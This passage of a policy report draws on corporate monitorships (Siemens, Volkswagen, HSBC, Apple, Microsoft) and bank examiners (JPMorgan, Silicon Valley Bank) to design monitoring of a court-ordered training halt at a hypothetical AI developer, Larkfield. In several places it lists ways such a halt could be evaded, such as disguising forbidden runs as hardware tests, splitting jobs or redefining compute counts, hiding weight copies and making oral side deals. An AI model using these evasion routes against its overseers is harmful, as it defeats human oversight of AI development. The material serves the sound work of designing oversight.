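Munich prosecutors raided Siemens in November 2006, about two years before Waigel started work as monitor, and the company made many of its reforms in between. Siemens pleaded guilty in December 2008, and the US Department of Justice listed the changes in the *Department's Sentencing Memorandum* (2008). Siemens had replaced nearly all of its top leaders, including the chairman, the chief executive and the heads of law, audit and compliance. It had more than 500 full-time compliance staff and had made all 450 of its auditors reapply for their jobs. It had also stopped signing contracts with business consultants, whom it had often used to pass on bribes, and stopped paying existing ones until it had reviewed every contract. This freeze, which began before Siemens had a monitor, is the closest the company came to a halt.

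The company's lawyers and accountants had also done much of the investigation. They billed over 1.5 million hours and held more than 1,750 interviews. Siemens promised not to dismiss or sue most employees if they told the investigators everything they knew, and it offered senior staff leniency case by case. More than 100 people provided information, including some who had been less than truthful before. A similar amnesty could be valuable at Larkfield, where an engineer who had helped to hide a copy of the weights would otherwise have good reason to stay quiet.

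Siemens had a strong financial reason to cooperate. The sentencing guidelines suggested a fine of $1.35 billion to $2.70 billion, but prosecutors asked for about $450 million, partly because of the company's cooperation and reforms. Siemens therefore saved at least $900 million before Waigel had made any recommendations. It also risked losing government contracts. According to the Taipei Times (2008), the company's internal investigations and reforms cost more than $1 billion, not counting its fines. That figure also predates Waigel, so it doesn't measure the cost of a monitor.

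ChinaCSR reported that Siemens itself had recommended Waigel. A US law firm that knew American bribery law supported him. He was to spend four years reviewing the company's compliance rules and financial controls and reporting on them to the American authorities. A federal court later examined some of his secret papers in *100Reporters LLC v. United States Department of Justice* (2018). His plan for the third year covered seventeen themes. It recorded that he had read about 10,000 documents, or 140,000 pages, and sat in on more than twenty compliance meetings.

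Norway's sovereign wealth fund had Siemens on a watch list at the time, so its ethics advisers, the Council on Ethics, followed the monitorship and met Waigel. The Council's *Recommendation to remove Siemens AG from the watch list* (2012) reports that Waigel's team interviewed over 880 employees in 2011 and looked closely at eleven countries, including China, Russia and Nigeria. Waigel made 114 recommendations in his first year, 29 in his second and nine in his third. By mid-2012, Siemens had carried out all of the first set and 86% of the second.

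Waigel had wide access, but Siemens usually knew where he was going. According to the court ruling, the Justice Department checked each year whether his plans were detailed enough to give the company notice of his movements. He had to give some notice to arrange hundreds of interviews in eleven countries, and this probably did little harm in a review of training courses and payment controls. Advance notice would do much more harm at Larkfield, where inspections would have to be unannounced.

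Waigel certified every year that Siemens was complying with the plea agreement. The Council on Ethics reported that his team found no corruption in 2011 that the company's own system had missed. But both could miss the same scheme. Three Siemens employees in Kuwait had agreed to pay €1.25 million in bribes to win a power plant contract worth €180 million, and neither Waigel's team nor the company's controls discovered the plan before an outsider tipped off the company that year. Siemens then responded well. It investigated, stopped the payment, dismissed three managers and told prosecutors.

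The most damaging evidence concerns China. 100Reporters (2021), a group of investigative journalists, sued to get Waigel's reports and combined the few readable pages with internal Siemens documents. Waigel had advised Siemens to review how it vetted the trading companies that resold its medical equipment to state hospitals. Siemens did so in early 2010, and its reviewers noted several warning signs, including that hospitals were choosing which trading company Siemens had to use and that some of these companies were the hospitals' own former purchasing departments. Five months later, two senior compliance officers confirmed in a memo that three of the four usual arrangements with trading companies could skip the vetting system. They admitted that under one of these arrangements, Siemens could not rule out secret deals between the trading company and the hospital.

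In October 2011, Waigel concluded that Siemens had fully implemented his first-year recommendations. 100Reporters points out that this was literally true, because he had recommended a review and Siemens had carried one out. Meng-Lin Liu, a compliance officer in China who had objected to the exemptions, lost his job (by mutual agreement, according to Siemens). He emailed his complaints to Waigel in November 2010, and it is unclear what Waigel did with them. A hospital president later confessed to a Chinese court that, in the year the monitorship ended, a Siemens manager had offered him about $300,000 for help winning bids. Siemens says it acts against distributors whenever it finds misconduct.

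If a judge orders Larkfield to review how it approves large training jobs, the company can comply fully and still approve a forbidden job the next day. The order should instead require the monitor to certify a fact about the machines, such as that no job above a certain size ran without approval.

Siemens's own statistics are also hard to interpret. Its reporting channels received 787 reports of possible misconduct in 2011, up from 582 the year before, while disciplinary sanctions fell from 448 to 306. This could mean that employees trusted the channels more or that managers became more lenient. 100Reporters' *Siemens Confidential* (2015) adds that the company repeatedly refused to discuss how it handled cases of misconduct and retaliation.

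Waigel probably deserves some credit for pushing the reforms into distant offices and keeping managers' attention on them for four years. But Siemens had already replaced its leaders, enlarged its compliance department and imposed a freeze on consultants before he arrived, when prosecutors were threatening it with far larger penalties. The drop from 114 recommendations to nine could equally mean that the company had fewer problems or that Waigel had fewer suggestions.

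### Volkswagen

Volkswagen was a less trustworthy company to supervise because it had already destroyed evidence. It admitted to fraud and obstructing justice, according to the Justice Department's announcement, *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. The government selected Larry Thompson to oversee the company during three years of probation.

As monitor under the guilty plea, Thompson assessed whether Volkswagen's compliance programme could prevent and detect fraud and environmental violations. As auditor under a civil consent decree, he checked whether the company was obeying that decree. Volkswagen's *Independent monitor*, part of its annual report for 2018, explains that the plea agreement kept his monitor's report secret, while he published his first audit in August 2018. A judge could copy this division at Larkfield by having the monitor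 publish whether the halt was holding and report the technical details privately.

NAFUSA's *Thompson report VW has work to do* (2018), from an association of former federal prosecutors, reports that Thompson's first audit found Volkswagen had only just begun the steps needed to prevent future scandals. He also complained that the company had blacked out parts of documents that it said were confidential communications with its lawyers. Euronews' *Volkswagen's compliance monitor urges greater transparency* (2018) quotes him disagreeing with some of those claims. Volkswagen promised to improve. The dispute was awkward for Thompson because he couldn't judge what a hidden passage contained without seeing it. A court could reduce this problem at Larkfield by listing records that the company may never withhold, such as chip logs and power readings, which contain no legal advice.

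Over the next two years, Volkswagen introduced or revised nearly 300 internal rules, by its own count, and expanded its whistleblower system. It wasn't quite ready on time, so an agreement gave it 90 more days to test the new measures before Thompson decided whether to certify them. He certified the programme in 2020, and his third and final audit that June found no new violations of the settlements he was auditing. He said Volkswagen was a better organisation than it had been three years earlier, but would need "continued vigilance".

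How much weight a clean audit deserves depends on how likely the auditor was to find a violation. Suppose that, before the audit, there is a probability *q* that a serious violation exists, and that the auditor would find it with probability *d*. If the auditor finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the probability that a violation exists anyway is

*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*).

If *q* is 20% and the auditor detects 90% of violations, a clean report lowers the probability of a violation to about 2%. If the auditor detects only 10%, the probability stays at about 18%, so a clean report is almost no evidence of compliance. Nobody has published a detection rate for Thompson's team. Larkfield's judge could measure its monitor's detection rate by having a trusted engineer start harmless practice runs without warning the monitor, then counting how many the monitor caught.

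It is hard to separate Thompson's influence from everything else that happened to Volkswagen. Its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned within days of the scandal in September 2015, well before there was a monitor. American and German prosecutors charged managers personally. The company had set aside $27.4 billion for the scandal by 2018, according to the Associated Press' *Monitor urges more openness at Volkswagen in wake of scandal*. All of this would have frightened an engineer thinking about cheating again.

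Regulators had also become better at catching cheats without help from inside the company. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' exhaust on the road, where software that recognised laboratory tests could not hide the emissions. In 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would start testing cars in ways they could not predict. Scher's test for unexplained gains in ability would similarly check Larkfield's public chatbot. But it would work only if Larkfield put the forbidden model on sale, which the company might not need to do, whereas Volkswagen had to sell its cars to profit from cheating.

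According to Collision Repair, the monitorship excluded Porsche AG and its American subsidiary, although the government had named both in its civil case. To avoid a similar gap, an order to halt Larkfield would have to cover its affiliates too.

Volkswagen's conduct after Thompson left is weaker evidence about the monitorship's effect than it might seem. The company still had a supervisor for some time after the monitorship ended, because in 2019 it had agreed with the Environmental Protection Agency to accept a second auditor for about three years so that it could keep selling to the US government, according to its annual report for that year. A fine soon after a monitor leaves also doesn't necessarily mean that the company has gone back to breaking the law. The European Commission fined Volkswagen about €500 million in 2021 for colluding with other carmakers over emissions technology, but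 the collusion had ended in 2014.

### Bristol-Myers Squibb

Frederick Lacey had more power than either Waigel or Thompson. Prosecutors in New Jersey had accused Bristol-Myers Squibb of inflating its sales by getting wholesalers to buy more of its drugs than they needed. Their 2005 agreement with the company allowed Lacey to require any steps he believed necessary for the company to comply. It also required the company to appoint a separate chairman, so Peter Dolan, who had held both jobs, remained only as chief executive.

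The following year, Bristol-Myers was trying to keep a generic copy of Plavix, its best-selling blood thinner, off the market. It reached a patent settlement with Apotex, the Canadian company that made the copy, but the settlement needed approval from the Federal Trade Commission. The regulator objected to a promise by Bristol-Myers not to launch a cheap version of its own to compete with Apotex. Bristol-Myers removed the promise from the written deal, but a senior executive repeated it orally and the company hid this from the regulator, which learned of it from Apotex. FBI agents searched the Bristol-Myers offices in July 2006. In September, Lacey recommended that the board dismiss Dolan, and it did so almost immediately.

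Lacey's advice clearly mattered, but the board was also under other pressure. Christopher Christie, the US Attorney who could revive the original charges, attended the board meeting. Apotex had also begun selling its copy of Plavix in August, which was costing Dolan's company a great deal of money, so Dolan might have lost his job anyway. A monitor backed by a prosecutor can apparently get a chief executive removed within days. It is much less clear that a monitor could do it alone, or that the government would send a prosecutor if it had lost interest in the case.

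The same events show that even a strong monitor may see little of what a company does. Bristol-Myers committed a new crime about a year into the monitorship. Because the promise was oral, Lacey could have read every company contract without finding it. If Larkfield agreed orally with another company to train a model there, its monitor might be as unlikely to find out. Bristol-Myers pleaded guilty in 2007 to making false statements to the regulator and paid a $1 million fine. Prosecutors let the original agreement expire on schedule that June.

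### HSBC

HSBC had a monitor for most of a five-year agreement, but progress was slow. The bank's controls against money laundering were so weak that Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers had passed at least $881 million through it. In December 2012, it agreed to pay about $1.9 billion to American authorities. Michael Cherkasky began work as monitor in 2013, with a mandate covering the bank's operations worldwide.

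In 2015, the Justice Department gave the court a summary of Cherkasky's latest report. He thought HSBC was acting in good faith but improving its compliance programme too slowly. Its computer systems were poorly connected, which made it hard to see everything a customer was doing, and some senior managers in the American business had fought their own internal auditors over critical findings. In February 2017, HSBC told investors that he still had significant concerns about the pace of progress and had found instances of potential financial crime. The agreement expired that December anyway, and prosecutors dropped the charges. If a halt had the same kind of fixed end date, Larkfield could wait for it to expire even if the monitor still had doubts.

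The public knows so little about Cherkasky's work partly because an appeals court blocked the release of his report. Hubert Moore, an HSBC mortgage customer with a complaint against the bank, wrote to John Gleeson, the judge overseeing the case, and asked to see it. The bank and the Justice Department objected, arguing that criminals could exploit the weaknesses it described and that employees would be less frank with future monitors. In 2016, Gleeson ordered the release of a partly blacked-out version. The federal appeals court in New York reversed him in 2017, holding that the report was not a judicial document and that judges have no general authority to supervise how prosecutors carry out these agreements.

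In 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, a leak of confidential reports that banks had sent to the US Treasury about suspicious payments. According to the files, HSBC moved tens of millions of dollars for a Ponzi scheme in 2013 and 2014, after learning about the fraud and while under the agreement. The bank said that it had met its legal duties to report. A suspicious activity report is not proof of a crime, and these reports existed partly because the bank's staff had noticed something wrong, but the money still moved. An alert at Larkfield would be equally useless if the chips kept running after a log flagged a forbidden training run.

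Firmer evidence came in December 2021, when Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined HSBC £63.9 million for serious weaknesses in its automated systems for spotting suspicious payments. The failures lasted from 2010 to 2018, which includes all of Cherkasky's monitorship. The fine shows that a large company can be under close supervision for years without fixing a central part of what it promised to fix. It doesn't prove that Cherkasky missed the weaknesses, since he may have reported them in private. The bank's size and old computer systems partly explain the delay. Larkfield could not give the same explanation, because leaving a training cluster idle requires no new software.

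### Apple

Judge Denise Cote appointed Michael Bromwich to monitor Apple for two years after it lost a 2013 trial over e-book prices. Apple had not chosen to cooperate and was appealing at the time. Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour plus a 15% administrative fee. His bill for the first two weeks was $138,432, equal to about 26 seconds of Apple's revenue at the time, but Apple still objected to the cost.

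The more serious dispute was about intrusion. Bromwich quickly asked to interview the chief executive, Tim Cook, other top executives and board members. Apple argued that he was conducting an unauthorised investigation, that he was distracting people who were creating products, and that his hourly rate gave him a financial reason to prolong the work. Bromwich replied that Apple had given him less access than any other organisation he had monitored. Cote refused to suspend the monitorship or remove him, and sent disputes about his fees and requests to another judge.

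In February 2014, the appeals court let the monitorship continue after recording a narrow reading of its scope that the government had accepted. Bromwich could assess whether Apple's antitrust training and policies were adequate and whether the company was communicating them to its staff. He could demand documents and interviews only for that purpose, and his role did not include investigating whether employees were obeying antitrust law. In May 2015, the court rejected Apple's attempt to disqualify him. The judges were uneasy about some of his conduct, especially a sworn statement he had submitted on the government's side, but they found no sufficient reason to remove him.

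A monitor with the same limits at Larkfield could check whether engineers had attended a course about the halt, but not whether they were training a model. An order to halt would have to state that the monitor may investigate breaches. Otherwise, Larkfield's lawyers would cite the Apple decision to oppose an investigation.

In October 2015, the Justice Department told Cote that Apple had never built a cooperative relationship with Bromwich, but advised her to end the monitorship because Apple now had meaningful antitrust policies and training. She ended it. So a hostile company may still obey an order, at least when it has little to lose. Training its staff in antitrust law did Apple little harm, but Larkfield would lose its whole programme of future models.

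### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's Technical Committee is the closest precedent in software, because its members were engineers who could read the source code. The settlement of the Windows antitrust case, which the court approved in November 2002, created the committee. The government chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. All three had to be experts in software design and programming. They could interview employees, inspect documents, and hire staff and consultants at Microsoft's expense. Microsoft also had to give them a permanent office on its campus near Seattle. They studied the code under a confidentiality agreement.

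The committee tested whether new versions of Windows let customers choose rival browsers and media players. Its harder task was checking Microsoft's documentation of the protocols Windows computers use to communicate with servers, which Microsoft had to provide so that other companies could build compatible products. It is difficult to tell whether a technical manual is complete by reading it, so the committee's engineers wrote software from the manuals and checked whether it worked. They found so many errors that Microsoft agreed in 2006 to rewrite the documentation and accept two more years of oversight for that part of the judgment. The oversight was due to last five years but, after further extensions, lasted eight and a half, ending in May 2011.

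The best practice for Larkfield's monitor to copy is probably the committee's testing of what Microsoft had produced, instead of asking Microsoft about it. Source code is less useful, because it shows what a program can do but not whether anyone has run it. The committee also had years to find errors in a manual, but Larkfield could finish a forbidden model in a few months.

The committee had two important weaknesses. It could not order Microsoft to do anything, so any serious dispute went to the government and then to the court. The judgment also kept the committee's findings out of court and barred its members from testifying, so the government would have had to prove any violation again with its own evidence. This rule may have encouraged Microsoft's engineers to talk openly. But during a halt, the same rule would waste days while a forbidden run continued, so a judge should let the monitor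 testify about at least the basic facts, such as which jobs ran and when.

The European Commission tried something similar in its own case against Microsoft, appointing the computer scientist Neil Barrett as monitoring trustee in 2005. Two years later, an EU court ruled that the Commission could not delegate its investigative powers to an independent trustee or make Microsoft pay for him. A European authority that wanted to put a monitor inside an AI developer might therefore need new legislation. The Commission could also fine Microsoft for each day it failed to comply, and it imposed penalties of €280.5 million in 2006 and €899 million in 2008. Microsoft had been resisting parts of the original order since 2004, so even fines of that size took years to work.

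The 2025 remedy in the Google search case copied much of the Microsoft model. After finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta rejected the government's request to make it sell its Chrome browser. He limited its contracts for default placement, ordered it to share some search data with competitors, and created a technical committee to help enforce the judgment for six years. Like Microsoft's committee, it consists of outside experts with access to source code under confidentiality rules. Its members' expertise is broader and includes artificial intelligence, economics and data security as well as software engineering. Mehta barred people with recent ties to Google or its competitors from serving, whereas one member of Microsoft's committee was a former Microsoft manager. The new committee also helps run the remedy by advising on who may receive Google's data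 and how to keep it safe.

The two committees show that courts can place engineers inside a leading technology company and keep them there for years. It is too early to know whether Google's committee will get better compliance than Microsoft's did. Neither committee had to enforce a ban on developing a product, and both depended on the government staying willing to go back to the judge.

### Gaps in the evidence

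Gallo and colleagues found that prosecutors were more likely to assign a monitor to a company if its offence was severe, and less likely if the company had reported the offence itself or had more independent directors. A monitored company that breaks the law again may therefore have been worse to begin with. If a monitored company improves, the monitor may not be the cause either, because companies usually get monitors just after a scandal, when their conduct may be at its worst and could improve anyway.

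Selection also affects which cases in that group become famous. Apple's relationship with Bromwich is unusually well documented because the company fought him in court. If a monitor elsewhere quietly stopped something serious in the first month, outsiders may never have heard about it. Participants' accounts are also biased, since the company wants to look reformed and the monitor wants to be hired again.

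Secrecy makes all of this worse. Matt Kelly, who publishes a newsletter on compliance, told 100Reporters that in 17 years he had found only one other monitor's report that became public. According to Courthouse News, Waigel opposed releasing his because he had promised Siemens confidentiality and thought future monitors would get less access if he broke the promise. In 2018, the court treated him as a kind of consultant to the Justice Department, which allowed the department to keep some of his advice secret even though Siemens had hired him. The court also found that the department had blacked out too much, including general descriptions of his methods. Monitors need those descriptions to learn from one another. Ford and Hess describe how the trustees of corrupt labour unions issued no public reports and rarely spoke to each other, so each had to work out a strategy alone.

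For years, the government had no systematic way to tell what worked either. Larence reported in 2009 that the Justice Department had no measures of whether its agreements with companies were effective. She suggested counting repeat offences or checking whether companies carried out the terms. The case of the Chinese resellers shows how the second measure can fail. Counting repeat offences is better, but it misses undiscovered offences.

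Above all, nobody knows what these companies would have done without a monitor. Siemens might have kept its reforms because its new leaders believed in them, or because it feared another billion-dollar penalty. Without Cherkasky, HSBC might have progressed even more slowly, or at the same pace. One company's history can't settle this, because no identical company went through the same scandal without a monitor.

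## Official reviews of examiners stationed in banks

Unlike the monitors at Siemens and HSBC, bank examiners are stationed with no set end date. An agency may keep a team at one large bank for decades, replacing its members as they move on. When a bank fails or loses a great deal of money, the government often publishes what its examiners knew, including internal emails and draft letters. These reviews reveal much more about examiners' daily work than the public has learned about any monitor's.

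### The daily work

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve (the Fed, America's central bank) do most of this work at the largest banks. Agencies seldom publish team sizes, so most available figures come from investigations. In 2012, the OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank. The Fed's team for Silicon Valley Bank, which was less than a tenth of JPMorgan's size, had 15 full-time members at the end of 2022, although the Fed had approved 20. Team sizes could be quite different now, after the staff cuts of 2025 and 2026. Almost all the OCC's income comes from fees it charges banks according to their size, and the Fed bills the largest banking groups for the cost of supervising them.

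Examiners spend most of their time on what the Federal Reserve calls continuous monitoring. They meet managers weekly, monthly or quarterly, read the risk reports that managers use, and exchange information with other regulators. They also examine single subjects, such as whether the bank could pay its depositors if they all wanted their money at once. In a "horizontal" examination, they ask several banks the same questions and compare the answers. The equivalent at Larkfield would be an inspector who attends the weekly meeting where managers allocate the chips, and also compares Larkfield's usage records with those of other developers.

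When examiners find a problem, they usually write it up as a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. The bank has to respond with a plan and a date for fixing it, and the examiners check the fix before they close the finding. They also rate the bank, normally once a year. One common scale runs from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) and covers capital, the quality of loans, management, earnings, cash and exposure to market prices. The ratings are confidential so that depositors don't panic over a bad one, but this also means the public can't tell whether supervisors are acting on it.

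A poor rating should lead to a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement in which the bank promises to fix specific problems. The Fed classes this as informal enforcement. If the bank still doesn't comply, the formal orders described earlier come next, so a bank can receive many warnings before anyone orders it to do anything.

### What JPMorgan's examiners did not see

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In early 2012, its London traders built up such large bets on corporate debt that rivals nicknamed one trader the London Whale. The bank eventually lost about $6.2 billion. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained internal records from the bank and the OCC and published its findings in March 2013.

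The bank had withheld much from its examiners. It had traded this portfolio for years but did not name it in its reports to the OCC until January 2012. Managers then told the OCC that they planned to shrink the portfolio, but over the next few months they tripled it, from $51 billion to $157 billion. The traders valued their positions in a way that understated the losses. The bank also stopped sending the OCC a monthly breakdown of the office's performance.

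But the examiners also failed to pursue things they could see. They did not notice that the monthly figures had stopped arriving. The reports they did receive showed that the office had exceeded a limit on its estimated daily losses, and that the bank had then adopted a new model that cut the estimate by about half, but the examiners didn't ask why. In December 2010, they had told the office to document its investment decisions properly. Its head, Ina Drew, objected at length, and the OCC did not check whether she had complied. When newspapers reported the trades in April 2012, the OCC at first accepted the bank's assurances that there was little to worry about.

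The New York Fed, the regional branch that supervises Wall Street, had its own team at JPMorgan. The Fed's inspector general found in 2014 that the team had identified the office's trading as a risk years earlier and planned examinations that it never carried out. The team hadn't told the OCC about its concerns.

An automatic alert for missing reports might have helped at JPMorgan, because a person who receives hundreds of reports a month may not notice that one is missing. More examiners would probably not have helped much, since dozens were already stationed there and apparently none of them sat in the office that lost the money. At Larkfield, software could alert the monitor within minutes when a machine stops sending its records, and the order could require Larkfield to suspend jobs on that machine until the records return.

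### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew over $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March. In April, staff working under Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review.

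According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, examiners knew about many of the bank's weaknesses. They had 31 findings open when the bank failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. The table tracks the main problems from their discovery to the bank's closure.

| Problem | When examiners noticed | What they did | Position on 10 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to cash in an emergency | 2021 | Issued six findings in November 2021 | All six still open, with the bank's rating for cash still satisfactory |
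| Weak board and risk management | 2021 or earlier | Considered a downgrade in late 2021, issued three findings in May 2022 and downgraded the bank in August | Memorandum of understanding still a draft |
| Exposure to interest rates | 2020 | Gave informal advice, then issued one finding in November 2022 | Downgrade planned but not final |
| Weak computer systems and security | 2019 | Issued findings and told the bank in 2021 to expect a memorandum, then dropped it | More than a dozen findings still open |

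Of the 31 findings, 15 had been open for over a year, including five classified as requiring immediate attention. Only one of the 31 was about interest rates, and examiners issued it less than four months before the bank failed. So examiners partly misjudged which risks mattered most, and they also left known problems unresolved.

A new, larger team took over in 2021 and soon thought that the bank's management deserved a poor rating. It delayed the downgrade, with the agreement of Fed officials in San Francisco and Washington, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before. After the downgrade, the memorandum of understanding had to pass through the San Francisco Fed, supervisors and lawyers in Washington, and the California regulator, which took more than seven months. Larkfield could have finished the 100-day training run in the earlier example twice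 in that time.

The examiners did not enforce even a clear rule. From July 2022, the bank repeatedly failed its own test of whether it would have enough cash in a crisis. This violated a Fed regulation, and the examiners should have demanded immediate action, but they accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational". A numerical limit on training would be much easier to apply than most banking rules, but Larkfield's staff could still describe a forbidden run as a hardware test, and an inspector who wanted to avoid an argument could accept that description.

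The bank had also exceeded its own limit for interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, it brought its measured risk back within the limit by assuming that depositors would keep their money in the bank for longer, just as JPMorgan had replaced its model of losses. Larkfield could do something similar by changing how it counts arithmetic operations or by splitting one run into several jobs. The court should therefore specify the counting method in the order and let Larkfield change it only with the monitor's consent.

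The Fed's internal checks on its supervisors did not catch any of this. Officials in Washington rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022 and praised the Silicon Valley Bank team. The colleagues grading the team had helped make many of its decisions. The secret practice runs suggested earlier would give Larkfield's judge a less biased measure of the monitor's work.

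### The argument over why the examiners were slow

Barr's reviewers blamed a culture of seeking consensus and ever more evidence, and uncertainty about who could decide. They also blamed politics. A 2018 law and the Fed's own rules had relaxed requirements for banks of this size, and staff said they felt pressure from above to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. The reviewers found no formal policy requiring this and conceded that its effect was hard to judge. But supervisors' scheduled hours at the bank fell by over 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing quickly, although the pandemic explains part of the drop.

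Others thought the examiners had focused on the wrong things. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared modern examination to management consulting and argued that supervisors already had powerful tools and needed to concentrate on the core risks that sink banks. Examiners made only one finding on interest rates, which supports this view. The six findings about cash fit it less well, because they concerned a core risk and still led to no repairs in sixteen months.

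Michelle Bowman, who took over supervision at the Fed in 2025, commissioned another review from a consulting firm, Starling. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* justifies the new review by noting that Fed insiders had written the first one quickly and with a limited scope. Bowman announced Starling's initial findings in September 2026. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's serious weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the bank failed. Some supervisors had thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain they were right. Starling rejected the claim that the 2018 changes or orders from Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, had caused the delay.

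That last conclusion deserves some caution. Senators questioned Starling's apparent ties to Quarles in correspondence (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), and Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the review of rewriting history. Bowman had voted for the looser rules. The Fed had not released the full report when she announced the findings, and *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) described the first instalment as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. Barr also had reasons to prefer his own explanation, which put some of the blame on policies he opposed. But reviewers under rival officials agree that the examiners knew enough to act earlier, feared acting without certainty, and often didn't know whose decision it was. These points of agreement matter more to a court designing a halt than who was to blame.

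### Deference at the New York Fed

Reviewers had found much the same thing fourteen years earlier. David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, told senators that the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked him in the spring of 2009 to study what supervisors had missed before the financial crisis (Beim 2014). His report drew on interviews with staff. Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014) recounts that he described managers who watered down findings through consensus and layers of vetting, and examiners who were afraid to contradict them. Several people told him that supervisors showed "excessive deference" to banks.

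Part of the explanation was that examiners needed bankers to give them information. Bloomberg's *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* quotes Beim's finding that many believed "a non-confrontational style will enhance that process". Examiners also needed their bosses to support them when a bank complained. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) quotes the report on how demoralising it was when that support seemed to be missing. One supervisor described his experience as "regulatory capture". According to ICBA's *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014), a blog post by a lobby group for small banks, officials asked Beim to remove the phrase.

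The New York Fed reorganised its supervision and hired more specialists. One of them was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011 to examine legal and compliance matters. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superior, Michael Silva, disagreed, pointing out that Goldman's published code of conduct had a section on conflicts. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released extracts in September 2014.

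In one recording, Silva described a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". The terms appeared to require Goldman to notify the Fed and get its consent. The team discussed pressing Goldman on this, but raised it gently near the end of a meeting, and some worried afterwards that they had been too forceful. The phrase "legal but shady" came up again when U.S. senators opened the hearing published as *Senate Hearing 113-570*.

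The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. It said it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance, not because she had raised concerns about any bank. Goldman said it did have policies on conflicts of interest. A federal judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in 2014, largely because the law protecting bank whistleblowers did not cover the kind of guidance she accused Goldman of ignoring, and an appeals court agreed. Neither court had to decide whether her superiors had been too soft.

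The recordings are good evidence of how those meetings sounded, but weaker evidence about the whole institution, because Segarra chose when to record and journalists chose what to publish. Beim's interviews cover more people, but they are opinions given just after a crisis, when staff had reason to blame the culture instead of themselves. Examiners' reluctance to confront a bank appears in both the recordings and the interviews, and Starling found a similar fear of acting in San Francisco, so it seems unlikely that one unhappy employee invented the problem.

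Dudley told the senators that a supervisor is more like a fire warden than a police officer on the beat. That reasonably describes keeping a bank healthy, where the supervisor and the bank mostly want the same result. A halt on training also requires policing. If Larkfield hires its monitor both to give advice and to catch it training a model, the monitor may neglect the second job to protect the relationship needed for the first. A judge could give the two jobs to different people, or drop the advice.

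### Where examiners should sit

In 2013, the OCC asked current and former senior supervisors from Australia, Canada, Singapore and the International Monetary Fund to review its work at large and midsize banks. The reviewers recommended moving resident examiners out of the banks and into shared OCC offices. Their first reason, quoted in Martens (2014), was that working inside a bank made it easier for examiners to talk to the bank but harder to talk to examiners at other banks. The second was that some junior examiners had stayed at the same bank for so many years that they could become stale and too familiar with its middle managers, which created a perception of capture.

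Jonathan Fiechter, who led the review, gave the first reason at least as much weight. He said in American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks* that shared offices would keep supervisors from becoming isolated and make their treatment of different banks more consistent. The review's report (OCC, 2013) also suggested sharing scarce specialists among several banks, with less time at each. Engineers who can recognise a disguised training run would be even scarcer, so a government that halted several AI developers at once would have the same reason to share them among the developers.

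The OCC accepted part of this advice. In its *Summary of Responses to Peer Review Recommendations* (2014), it promised to move large-bank examiners to a different large bank every five years in cities that had more than one. It also planned to reduce the number working on site at each bank without reducing the number assigned to it, according to American Banker's *OCC Plans to Rotate Resident Examiners at Large Banks*. About 130 of its 580 large-bank examiners already worked in shared OCC space. The title of Bloomberg's article suggests that the more ambitious plan to take examiners out of the banks did not last through the first Trump administration.

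The same group of reviewers returned in 2016 and judged the OCC's supervision more effective than it had been three years earlier, according to Mondaq's *OCC Bank Supervision Improving, Says Peer Review*. They were assessing whether the agency had followed their own advice, so their judgment isn't very independent evidence. It also doesn't isolate the effect of relocating examiners, because the OCC made many other changes over the same period.

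Barr's reviewers did not name the examiners' location as a main cause of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, but location may matter more at an AI developer. An inspector has to be in the building to count chips, look for unlisted machines and talk to engineers who don't want to put something in writing. But the people who decide whether a job breaks the order could read the logs remotely and avoid socializing with Larkfield's staff. Having a small team on site and a separate team to judge its evidence would keep most of the access with less of the familiarity. Five years also seems too long to keep the same people on site, although replacing them every few months would leave inspectors with less knowledge of the systems, which Larkfield could exploit.

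### Supervision since 2025

American supervisors are now changing much of the system these reviews describe. Bowman argues in *Modernizing Supervision And Regulation* that examiners drifted towards subjective or tangential issues and should concentrate on material financial risks. The Fed published operating principles along these lines in October 2025. That month, Quartz's *Federal Reserve plans to cut banking oversight staff by 30%* reported a plan to cut the Fed's supervision division in Washington from 500 people to 350. The regional Fed banks employ most examiners, so this was not a 30% cut in examiners.

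In early 2026, the Fed told banks that it would review the open findings against them and drop those that didn't meet its new standard. An internal memo described in Bloomberg's *Federal Reserve to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws* limited findings to problems with a significant chance of causing unusual financial harm if not fixed. Concerns about policies, procedures or controls would no longer be enough for a finding. Examiners could downgrade some findings to observations, which a bank may leave unresolved.

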